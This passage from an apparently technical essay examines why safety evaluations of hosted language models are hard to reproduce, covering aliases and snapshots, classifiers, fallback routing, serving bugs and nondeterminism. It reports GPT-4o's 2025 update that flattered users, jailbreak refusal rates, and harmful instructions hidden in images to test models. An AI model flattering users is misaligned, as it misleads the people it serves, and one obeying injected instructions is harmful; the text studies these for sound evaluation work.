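| gemini-3.5-flash | No | A "stable" model until Google redirected the name to gemini-3.6-flash |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Yes | Three successive releases between April and June 2025 |

The two Claude names differ by one digit, and only Anthropic's documentation shows that they follow different rules. The documentation changes over time, so a reader may also need the version of it that applied on the day of the test.

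The same difficulty affects software that checks for pinning. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) list "No Model Version Pinning" among nine poor coding practices in programs that use language models. They built a tool to detect these practices in source code and found at least one in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects, but this figure doesn't show how many failed to pin a version. The names alone don't show that claude-sonnet-4-5 can be redirected to a different snapshot while claude-sonnet-4-6 is fixed, so a tool that checks only the code would need a current list of each provider's rules to distinguish them.

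### Two evaluations on either side of a move

Suppose the two teams in the earlier invented example, which got harmful answers to 4% and 7% of their 500 requests, had both tested gpt-realtime-mini and cited it only by that name. If the first team ran its test on January 5, 2026 and the second on January 20, OpenAI's January 13 change would have come between the two tests.

If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, assuming the answers were independent. But the alias led to different snapshots on the two dates:

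- *a*(gpt-realtime-mini, January 5) = gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06
- *a*(gpt-realtime-mini, January 20) = gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15

A reader can work this out because both teams gave dates and OpenAI published the old and new IDs. While both snapshots remain available, the second team can run its test on each. If the October snapshot gives about 4% and the December one about 7%, the change of snapshot probably explains the disagreement. If both give about 7%, the cause is more likely a difference in method or a change OpenAI made to something other than the weights. With only 500 requests per snapshot, chance could still affect the comparison, so the team might want to send more.

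If the first team had reported only "January 2026," the reader couldn't tell which snapshot it had used. If it had sent half its requests before January 13 and half after, the expected result would be about 5.5%, which matches neither snapshot. If both teams had used chat-latest, even exact dates wouldn't help much, because OpenAI doesn't identify the underlying releases in its announcements.

Developers can have trouble finding out when an alias moved to a new snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asks when gpt-4o began pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. Another replies with a list of 25 aliases and the snapshots they currently point to, but without dates. When pressed, the second user recalls that the alias moved about a month after the snapshot's release, but an evaluator would need an official record. The same user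 adds that most of the aliases have only ever had one snapshot to point to, so many papers that cite an alias may still identify the right snapshot.

### Changed behavior behind a familiar name

In April 2025, OpenAI changed what ChatGPT users received under the name GPT-4o several times within a few days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to the model on April 25. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

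OpenAI said that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but had made the model sycophantic when combined. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company's usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

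During those days, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred first to the old version, then to the updated version, then to the updated version with a new system prompt, and finally to the old version again. While OpenAI was rolling out each change, two users could have had different versions. Ristea and Mavroudis's claim that the update made earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning invalid is too strong by their own definitions. The earlier results remained true of the system that researchers had tested, but for a few days the name no longer referred to that system. Once OpenAI had restored the old version, the results may have applied again. A researcher who had tested a dated snapshot through the developer service had cited a separate release, so the update in ChatGPT didn't change what that citation meant.

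*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) started much of the public debate about changing models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. In the most widely quoted result, from the first version of the paper, accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

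Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite." Neither version was reliably working out the answer. On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, even if they are equally bad at telling primes from composites.

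Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used equal numbers of primes and composites, and reported 84% for March and 51% for June. The June score supports the objection, since a model that always gave the same answer would score about the same. The March score is harder to reconcile with it, because a model that nearly always said "prime" should also have scored about 50%. The objection is therefore enough to discount the dramatic first figures, but not to show that the model lost no ability.

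A refusal rate measures what a model does by default, so a change in default answers can make an old result misleading. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* tested GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions, such as requests for help with illegal ways to make money. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March 2023 and 5% in June. Under one well-known jailbreak, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. A reader who applied the March figures to the June version would have overestimated its risk on this test.

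OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dated IDs, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, and moved the alias gpt-4 from the first to the second in late June. Users of the alias got the new behavior without changing any code, though they could have kept using the March version for a time if they had pinned its ID.

### How far pinning can be trusted

There is a good case that citing a pinned snapshot is enough for most purposes. It would have prevented the confusion over gpt-4 in 2023, and it would distinguish the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots whose leak rates differed widely in Evertz and colleagues' tests. It also takes an evaluator almost no effort. Providers have a commercial reason to keep their promises not to change pinned models, because customers build products on them and many would complain if those products suddenly behaved differently. Providers themselves announced most of the moves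 described in this section, which suggests that they are usually willing to disclose a change of model.

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a snapshot's dated ID gives later users no way to verify that the configuration behind it has stayed the same, so they have to trust the provider. A provider could also hide a change by adjusting the new configuration until it gives the expected answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask. Ristea and Mavroudis present this as a threat to plan for and don't report a case of it.

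A DOI also depends on trust in an organization, but the archive that hosts the file usually has no stake in a study's conclusions about it, whereas a model provider may have a large stake in its model's safety results.

Whether a snapshot ID is enough depends on the study's claim. If the study is about the weights, perhaps because it compares two rounds of safety training, the ID is as reliable as the company's promise not to change them. If the study reports how often a public service gives harmful answers, the ID may not be enough even if the company keeps that promise, because the promise doesn't cover the classifiers that block some of those answers.

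## What can change around fixed weights

A model may start to behave differently under the same ID even if Anthropic keeps its promise about the weights. Anthropic says the most likely cause would be an update to the serving infrastructure, and it describes the differences these updates occasionally produce as minor.

Anthropic sounded more certain in April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that the company hadn't altered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. He could not see "anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). His reply addressed the model file well, but a hosted model's answers depend on much more than that.

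### From request to answer

The table follows a request through the layers of a served system, in roughly the order it meets them.

| Layer | Who can change it | Would the model ID show the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The provider or cloud company | No |
| Input classifiers | The provider | No |
| System prompt | The provider in its own apps, the customer through the developer service (the API) | No |
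| Weights | The provider | Yes, if new weights always get a new ID |
| Reasoning setting | The customer, or the provider by changing the default | No |
| Sampling | The provider, and for some models the customer | No |
| Output classifiers | The provider | No |
| Tools | The provider, the customer, and anyone who writes what a tool retrieves | No |

Routing can affect which hardware runs the model. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own optimizations. Anthropic holds all three to what it calls "strict equivalence standards," so customers shouldn't notice which chip produced an answer.

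Some input classifiers use the model's own computation instead of running as a separate stage before it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all of Fable 5's traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic also considers "trust signals" from a customer's account and loosens some safeguards for organizations it has verified. Two customers can therefore send the same request to the same model ID and get different outcomes.

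A provider can rewrite the system prompt in its own apps at any time. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting models to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

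The reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on April 7 after users complained. On March 26, it also introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded a model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, which it fixed on April 10. A user who stayed with Opus 4.6 and never changed a setting could have used four altered configurations of Claude Code in under seven weeks. These changes did not affect teams that tested Opus 4.6 through the API, where they supplied their own prompts and settings.

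Evaluators often try to control sampling by setting the temperature. OpenAI doesn't allow this for GPT-6 Astra. It also doesn't accept custom values for top_p, a related setting that limits the choice to the most likely next words, so evaluators have to use OpenAI's values for both.

Output classifiers check the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. GPT-6 Astra also has "misalignment monitoring," which looks for problems during agent work and can stop a conversation for review. These checks run alongside the work, so they may interrupt two similar runs at different steps.

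Tools can affect a model's output in ways that even the provider doesn't control. A web search can return different pages next month, which may change the model's answer. Anthropic's classifiers also process the results, so different pages may also affect whether the model answers at all. Providers also change their agent software. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI made its Agents API compact long conversations in the background by default. Previously, the agent waited for compaction to finish.

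### Why safety results are especially exposed

Most uses of a model never trigger its strictest safeguards. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, which is when a declined request is passed to a different model. A study of how well Fable 5 translates French could probably ignore the classifiers, but a safety test has to account for them because it deliberately includes the kinds of request they are meant to catch.

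Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, show how much safeguards can matter when the weights stay the same. The test uses 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model tries to turn each one into a working attack and can earn up to 16 "flags" for its progress. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks its cybersecurity safeguards, captured an average of 10.75 flags, compared with 5.56 for the older Opus 4.8. When Anthropic applied Fable 5's safeguards, 407 of 410 attempts triggered them, after an average of 27 turns.

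Anthropic concludes that Fable 5's hacking ability is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers trigger. But for a graph in its launch announcement, Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, and reported that the classifiers prevented any progress. The same weights can therefore appear to be the strongest model in the comparison, equivalent to an older model, or unable to do the task.

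Someone worried about thieves stealing the weights needs the result without safeguards, which Anthropic also considers most relevant to its own risk assessment. To learn what the public can do with Fable 5, a reader needs a result with safeguards and an account of what happened to the requests the safeguards stopped.

### Fallback on Claude Fable 5

Fallback works differently in Anthropic's apps and in its API. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the apps automatically rerun a blocked request on an Opus model, show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that produced it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

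The API has no automatic fallback unless the developer requests it. Otherwise, a request that a classifier declines comes back as a refusal, with "refusal" in a field called stop_reason. Technically, this is a successful response, with the same status code (200) as an ordinary answer, so a test script that looks only for errors could record the refusal as a blank reply. Another field gives the reason, for which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five named categories:

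| Category | What the classifier suspects |
|---|---|
| cyber | Help with cyber harm, such as writing malware |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | An attempt to make the model reveal its internal reasoning in its answer |
| general_harms | A breach of the usage policy in some other area |

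The category can also be empty. Anthropic warns that legitimate work can trigger the cyber, bio, frontier_llm and general_harms classifiers, so the category doesn't prove that a request was harmful. Evaluators have particular reason to watch for reasoning_extraction refusals, because test prompts often ask a model to fill in a "thinking" section before its answer, which Anthropic lists as a common cause. A harmless question could therefore be refused because of the format the testers chose.

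To enable fallback, a developer adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request. They can list up to three models for the API to try in order, or choose "default" to let Anthropic choose one based on the category. Some categories, including `reasoning_extraction`, have no recommended fallback model, so the refusal stands under the default setting.

Anthropic can change its fallback recommendations, and its model listings don't include each model's default routing. When Fable 5 launched, its fallback model was Opus 4.8. The help page for the apps now lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. A tester who asked the same biology question in June and in the autumn could have received answers from two different Opus models, even if Fable 5's classifier had blocked the question both times.

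How quickly a team sends its requests can also affect the results. If the fallback model is overloaded, or the customer has reached its usage limit for that model, the API returns the original refusal. A team that sends hundreds of requests at once may therefore record more refusals than one that spreads them over a day. This kind of fallback also doesn't work in a batch, which is a large set of requests submitted together, so the team has to collect the refused requests and resubmit them to another model.

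When fallback does occur, the response contains three pieces of evidence:

- **model** names the model that produced the returned message.
- **A fallback block** in the content marks the handoff. It names the model that declined and the one that took over, and gives the refusal category.
- **usage.iterations** lists every attempt. If Fable 5 declined and Opus 4.8 took over, Fable 5 appears in an entry of type "message" and Opus 4.8 in one of type "fallback_message".

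A fallback_message entry doesn't prove that the user got an answer, because the fallback model can refuse too. The stop_reason field shows whether it did.

The fallback block can also be missing. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API keeps a record of the model that took over. If the customer continues the conversation with fallback turned on, the API can send later messages straight to that model. These responses have no fallback block because Fable 5 hasn't declined the messages, but the model field and usage.iterations still show which model replied. For example, if the second message in a ten-message test triggers a classifier, Opus might also answer the third to tenth messages, even if Fable 5 would have accepted them. Anthropic describes this routing as "best-effort," so a repeat of the test might not follow the same path.

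A single reply can come from two models. A classifier can stop Fable 5 partway through an answer, and if the developer is streaming the reply (receiving it piece by piece), the fallback model continues from the text already written. The start of the stream will already have identified the model as Fable 5, so the tester must check later in the stream for the change. Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial answer and the fallback model starts again. The grader may therefore see a different reply depending on whether the team streams, a choice made for purely technical reasons.

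### One rate from two models

Return to the first team in the invented example, which found 20 harmful answers to 500 requests. Suppose it had turned fallback on, and that its records show the following:

| Who answered | Answers | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested model | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| The fallback model | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| Both together | 500 | 20 | 4% |

The 4% is a weighted average of the two rates. If *q* is the share of requests that the fallback model answers, and *a* and *b* are the harmful rates for the requested and fallback models, the combined rate is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. Here the formula gives 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%.

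The 4% rate of harmful answers fairly describes what a user with fallback would have received on this test, although neither model gave harmful answers at that rate. In its system card, Anthropic similarly describes Fable 5's overall behavior as generally a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

Without fallback, the same classifier decisions would have produced 300 refusals. Counting the refusals as harmless gives 2 harmful answers out of 500, or 0.4%, while excluding them gives 2 out of 200, or 1%. The team could publish 0.4%, 1% or 4% as a correctly calculated rate under the same model ID.

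None of these figures is the rate of harmful answers for the requested model's weights on the full test. The classifier sent 300 of the 500 requests to the fallback model instead. The requested model might have answered none or all of those 300 harmfully, so its total could be anywhere from 2 to 302 out of 500, or 0.4% to 60.4%. Because the classifier sent the fallback model the requests that looked most dangerous, that model's higher rate (6%, compared with 1%) doesn't show that it is less safe.

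A change of fallback model alone could explain the second team's 7%. If the provider had switched to one that gave 33 harmful answers to the same 300 requests, the total would be 2 + 33 = 35, which is what the second team found. The requested model and its classifiers would be unchanged, and the two reports would disagree because of a fallback model that neither team named.

### Safeguards that left no trace

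This accounting depends on the provider disclosing when it intervenes. For a few days in June 2026, Anthropic didn't disclose its interventions for one group of Fable 5 requests.

Fable 5 came out on June 9 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph, which Willison (2026) reproduces, described safeguards against using the model to develop other leading AI models, for example by building the systems that train them. Unlike the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, these would "not be visible to the user." Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

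Anthropic named three possible methods: modifying the user's prompt, using steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors shift a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activations. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often added to the original ones. If Anthropic had added weights this way, it could have truthfully said that it hadn't altered the original weights, even though the added ones would have helped produce the answer. It didn't specify which methods it used in practice.

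Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that the covert loss of access made Anthropic look "anti-science." Anthropic apologized on June 10 for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible. From that week, it was to switch flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8.

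In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it first chose hidden safeguards because visible ones take time to make robust, since users can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden safeguards can be narrower and so interrupt fewer legitimate users. A spokesperson warned that users might now see more false alarms while Anthropic refined the new classifiers.

For an evaluator, though, hidden safeguards are much worse than a high rate of false alarms. A team that tested Fable 5's ability to help with AI research in those first days could have measured a deliberately weakened system. The response would have named Fable 5 and shown no handoff, because no other model had taken over. The safeguards affected only a small share of traffic, but they could have affected much of such a test, since it would consist largely of the requests they targeted. The system card warned careful readers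 that answers could be weakened, but they couldn't tell which ones were.

Anthropic also changed the system card on June 11, replacing its description of the safeguards and removing a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version. Readers who follow a paper's undated citation to the card may therefore find a description of safeguards that weren't in place during the paper's tests.

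### A new biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then relaxed this in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reports that a new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. The model kept its name and its ID, claude-fable-5.

To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which requests the classifier should allow, asked experts for comments, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could then get help from Fable 5 with interpreting laboratory results or understanding symptoms. Requests in areas such as virology and molecular design continued to fall back to Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests.

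The effect on an old result depends on what the researchers measured. If a team asked 100 harmless biology questions in July and 80 fell back, an 85% reduction would leave 12, although Anthropic's figure comes from its own testing and might not hold for a particular set of questions. A reader who relied on the July result would greatly overestimate how often Fable 5 turns away ordinary users. Results for clearly dangerous requests might have changed much less, if Anthropic's check was sound.

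Identifying the classifier requires the platform as well as the date. Anthropic's help page gives August 6 as the date of the update on the company's own services, and lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as "to follow." In the following days, two teams could have tested the same weights on different clouds with different biology safeguards.

### Changes that nobody intended

In August and September 2025, several Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the software that served them. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report that the company updated as it investigated, at first described two bugs. The company's final account described three, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes:

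- A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected Claude Sonnet 4. It began on August 5 with a small percentage of requests and reached 16% in its worst hour, on August 31.
- A wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for a chip, mishandled the step that picks out the most likely next words. This affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

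If the routing error struck at random, it would have affected about 80 of every 500 requests that a team sent to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The team could not have detected this from the model ID, and Anthropic was still looking for the causes in September. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made users' reports hard to connect. The company had similar trouble with Claude Code in 2026, when neither its internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems users reported. Even a provider that discloses every change it knows about may be unable to tell an evaluator at the time that the system has changed.

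OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. On September 25, it announced that it had fixed a bug in image encoding, the conversion of pictures into a form the model can process. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations, but it listed the fix under the existing IDs, gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna.

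Safety teams had as much reason as anyone to follow that advice. Testers sometimes hide a harmful instruction in a picture to see whether a model obeys it. If a bug keeps the model from reading the picture properly, it may pass the test only because it missed the instruction, then fail once the provider fixes the bug.

### Is a model with a new classifier a new version?

Whether Fable 5 became a new version in August depends on the claim someone wants to make about it. In the earlier notation, let *c*₁ be a test on Anthropic's own service on August 5 and *c*₂ the same test on August 7. If Anthropic kept its promise about the weights, *w*(*r*(claude-fable-5; *c*₁)) equals *w*(*r*(claude-fable-5; *c*₂)), but the full configurations, *r*(claude-fable-5; *c*₁) and *r*(claude-fable-5; *c*₂), differ.

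A claim about the weights, such as that a certain kind of training made the model more honest, would still hold after the update. A claim about how the product handles biology questions would need a new test, but one about tax questions would probably still hold, because the new classifier shouldn't affect them. Ristea and Mavroudis's test of whether two configurations are "materially different" works well here, as long as whoever reports a result has stated what the claim is about.

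Providers don't consistently name models by product or by weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but separate IDs, which suits claims about the product. However, Fable 5 kept its ID when its biology classifier changed, so that ID is better suited to claims about the weights. At launch, Anthropic also planned to give some biologists access to Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. For a test of biological misuse, that would be a very different product under the same name.

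Providers could assign a new model ID whenever they change a classifier, but they have a good reason not to let customers pin an old classifier. If attackers find a way around a classifier, the provider needs to replace it for everyone at once, and a customer who kept the old version would keep the weakness too. Providers can still tell customers which safeguards are in place. Anthropic's help page already gives the date of the August classifier update, which evaluators can cite even though they can't go back to the earlier classifier.

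Outsiders also have limited ways to test claims about the weights. They can test Fable 5's weights only through its safeguards, unless Anthropic approves them to use Mythos 5. If the classifiers block most of a test's requests, the remaining answers give little evidence of how the weights would respond to the blocked ones. An outside team that wants to study the weights may therefore have to limit its claims to the product.

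The same question arises with faults such as the image-encoding bug. OpenAI doesn't say whether its fix changed any weights. If it didn't, results from September 22 to 25 are a poor guide to what those weights can do with a properly encoded image, and a team studying that should replace them. But customers used the faulty system for three days, so a study of the risks they faced should keep the original results.

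## How repeatable results are under one model name

Suppose the first team in the invented example repeats its test an hour later, with the same 500 requests and the same model ID, and gets 22 harmful answers instead of 20. This could happen even if the system hasn't changed.

After a lasting change in behavior, such as one caused by a new safety classifier, results will vary around a new rate until something else changes. The metadata that the provider returns with each answer can also change while the model's behavior stays the same. Before a team concludes from a new answer or new metadata that the model has changed, it needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

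### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible token a score, and the serving software usually picks a token at random, favoring those with higher scores. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same request should in theory get the same answer.

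*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this random choice from numerical variation, which is small differences in the scores. Testers can fix the random choice with a seed, a starting number for the software's random number generator. But a seed has no effect on numerical variation, which can change an answer even at temperature zero.

These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. Horace He added the same eight numbers in many orders and got 102 different totals in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025).

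A common explanation for varying results is that a chip's processors finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He found this incomplete, because a graphics chip that repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. He attributes the variation in most hosted models to batching. A server processes several users' requests together to save time, and its software divides up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see. Other users' requests can therefore change the rounding in the calculations that produce an answer, even though their text isn't used in those calculations.

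*LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences carry through the model's layers and from one token to the next. They can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026). The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

He tested this by giving an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City."

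He then changed the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model. He hadn't fully optimized them, but providers may still prefer the faster ones.

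Accuracy can vary as well as wording. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which batch size, the number and type of chips, and numerical precision all affected the accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts token probabilities, so it may also affect results at higher temperatures, when the software chooses tokens at random.

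### OpenAI's system fingerprint

In November 2023, OpenAI began letting developers set a seed and added a `system_fingerprint` field to its responses. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the fingerprint as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration behind an answer. It says infrastructure updates might change the fingerprint "a few times a year," and answers will "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match.

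In the guide's demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. All five responses had the same fingerprint but contained four different texts. OpenAI also says in the guide that the fingerprint changes whenever the request settings do, yet an earlier set of five requests, at temperature 0.7 and without a seed, had returned that same fingerprint.

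Microsoft warns Azure customers that raising the limit on an answer's length generally makes answers less repeatable, even when they set a seed. This fits He's explanation, because every extra token is another chance for two scores to be nearly tied.

*Create chat completion*, in OpenAI's current developer reference, lists both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated and states that "determinism is not guaranteed." Ristea and Mavroudis add that the fingerprint is missing from OpenAI's newer Responses API, which the company recommends for new projects.

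### What changing fingerprints show

Ristea and Mavroudis surveyed the fingerprints of six OpenAI model names between March 11 and May 10, 2026. In each measurement, they sent the same request 100 times to one name, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. They used the same prompt, account and internet address throughout, so any change in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI. They collected 11,600 observations per name, or 69,600 in all.

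| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable model name had 37 fingerprints in two months, far more than expected from OpenAI's statement that they change a "few times a year". The dated snapshots also had many fingerprints.

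The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 fingerprints, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The gpt-4.1 alias and its April 2025 snapshot shared 156. No other pair of names shared any, so no fingerprint in the survey appeared under two different snapshots. A team that had tested gpt-4o that spring and kept the fingerprints could therefore probably have used the survey to identify which snapshot had answered.

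However, the gpt-4.1 alias returned 67 fingerprints that never appeared under the snapshot. The survey may have missed some rare ones by chance, or OpenAI may have served the alias from additional machines.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the configuration behind a pinned name "drifts and rotates continuously." The survey shows that `system_fingerprint` isn't a stable identifier and, if the field means what OpenAI says, that requests under one name reach many configurations. But the survey reports no comparison of the answers, so it can't show that the model's behavior changed. A new fingerprint might reflect only a software update with no noticeable effect on the answers, which wouldn't make the configuration "materially different" in Ristea and Mavroudis's sense. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says only that developers "may see different outputs" when the fingerprint changes.

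### The same 100 requests on another day

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They first compared its answers to check whether it judged consistently. They preregistered this check, fixing the method and the pass mark before collecting the results.

Zhu and Zhang used a Qwen model with a dated ID, qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26, as a judge. They sent it 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten candidate solutions at temperature zero, and sent byte-identical requests at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the rankings were identical, below the pass mark of 99. All the response metadata they recorded, including the model name, was the same both times. The fingerprints matched only because the provider had left that field empty in both runs.

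Zhu and Zhang first called the problem "overnight drift," which implied that something had changed between the two days. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days and compared every pair of runs. The difference *d* is the median agreement between runs on the same day minus the median between runs on different days. Random variation should lower both medians about equally and leave *d* near zero. If the model had changed overnight, runs from different days should agree less, making *d* positive.

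The medians were 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% on different days, so *d* was half a percentage point. The original 78% was within the same-day range of 73% to 83%. Zhu and Zhang dropped the idea of overnight drift because the judge was just as inconsistent within a single day.

The 95% interval for *d* ran from −3 to 4 points, so this test could have missed a small change. A second round, over five days in August 2026, gave medians of 81.5% and 81.0% and a narrower interval of −1 to 3 points. The judge's consistency varied by day, from 78.0% on the worst day to 82.5% on the best. Nothing in the metadata distinguished the worst day from the others.

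If a provider spreads requests across several configurations all day, this method can't distinguish the differences between them from random variation, because those differences lower both medians. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that they can't tell from outside whether batching, some other feature of the software or a rotation of configurations caused the disagreement.

### Four providers compared

Zhu and Zhang also sent the 100 requests to each of four providers five times a day for two days, or 4,000 requests in all. The table gives the median share of rankings that matched between runs on the same day.

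| Provider | Model | Identical rankings | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | deepseek-v4-flash | 87.9% | One constant value |
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen | qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26 | 77.5% | None |
| Mistral | mistral-small-2603 | 74.0% | None |

For every provider, the figure for different days was within half a point of the same-day figure. The providers ran different models, so the table doesn't show which provider's servers are most consistent.

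The OpenAI result helps interpret the fingerprint survey because every response was labeled gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, one of the surveyed snapshots. Rankings matched 85.4% of the time when two responses had the same fingerprint and 88.4% of the time when the fingerprints differed. If new fingerprints usually meant new behavior, the second figure should have been clearly lower. This was only one task, and some fingerprint changes may still matter, but a new fingerprint alone is poor evidence that an old safety result no longer holds.

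A constant fingerprint doesn't guarantee identical answers either. DeepSeek's fingerprint, which included the software build, the numerical precision and a date, never changed during the test, but about one ranking in eight still differed between runs. Some requests are evidently much more repeatable than others, since DeepSeek gave exactly the same badly formatted reply to one of the 100 requests in all ten runs.

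Repeatability also varies by model. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions*, repeatedly asked eight open models on a commercial service to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. The average overlap between a model's lists ranged from 39% to 96% across models. The larger of two gpt-oss models was much less consistent than the smaller one, so a team can't assume that a bigger model will be more repeatable. Sarkar warns that the study couldn't have distinguished nondeterminism from the host silently changing a model under the same name.

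### A test on a private server

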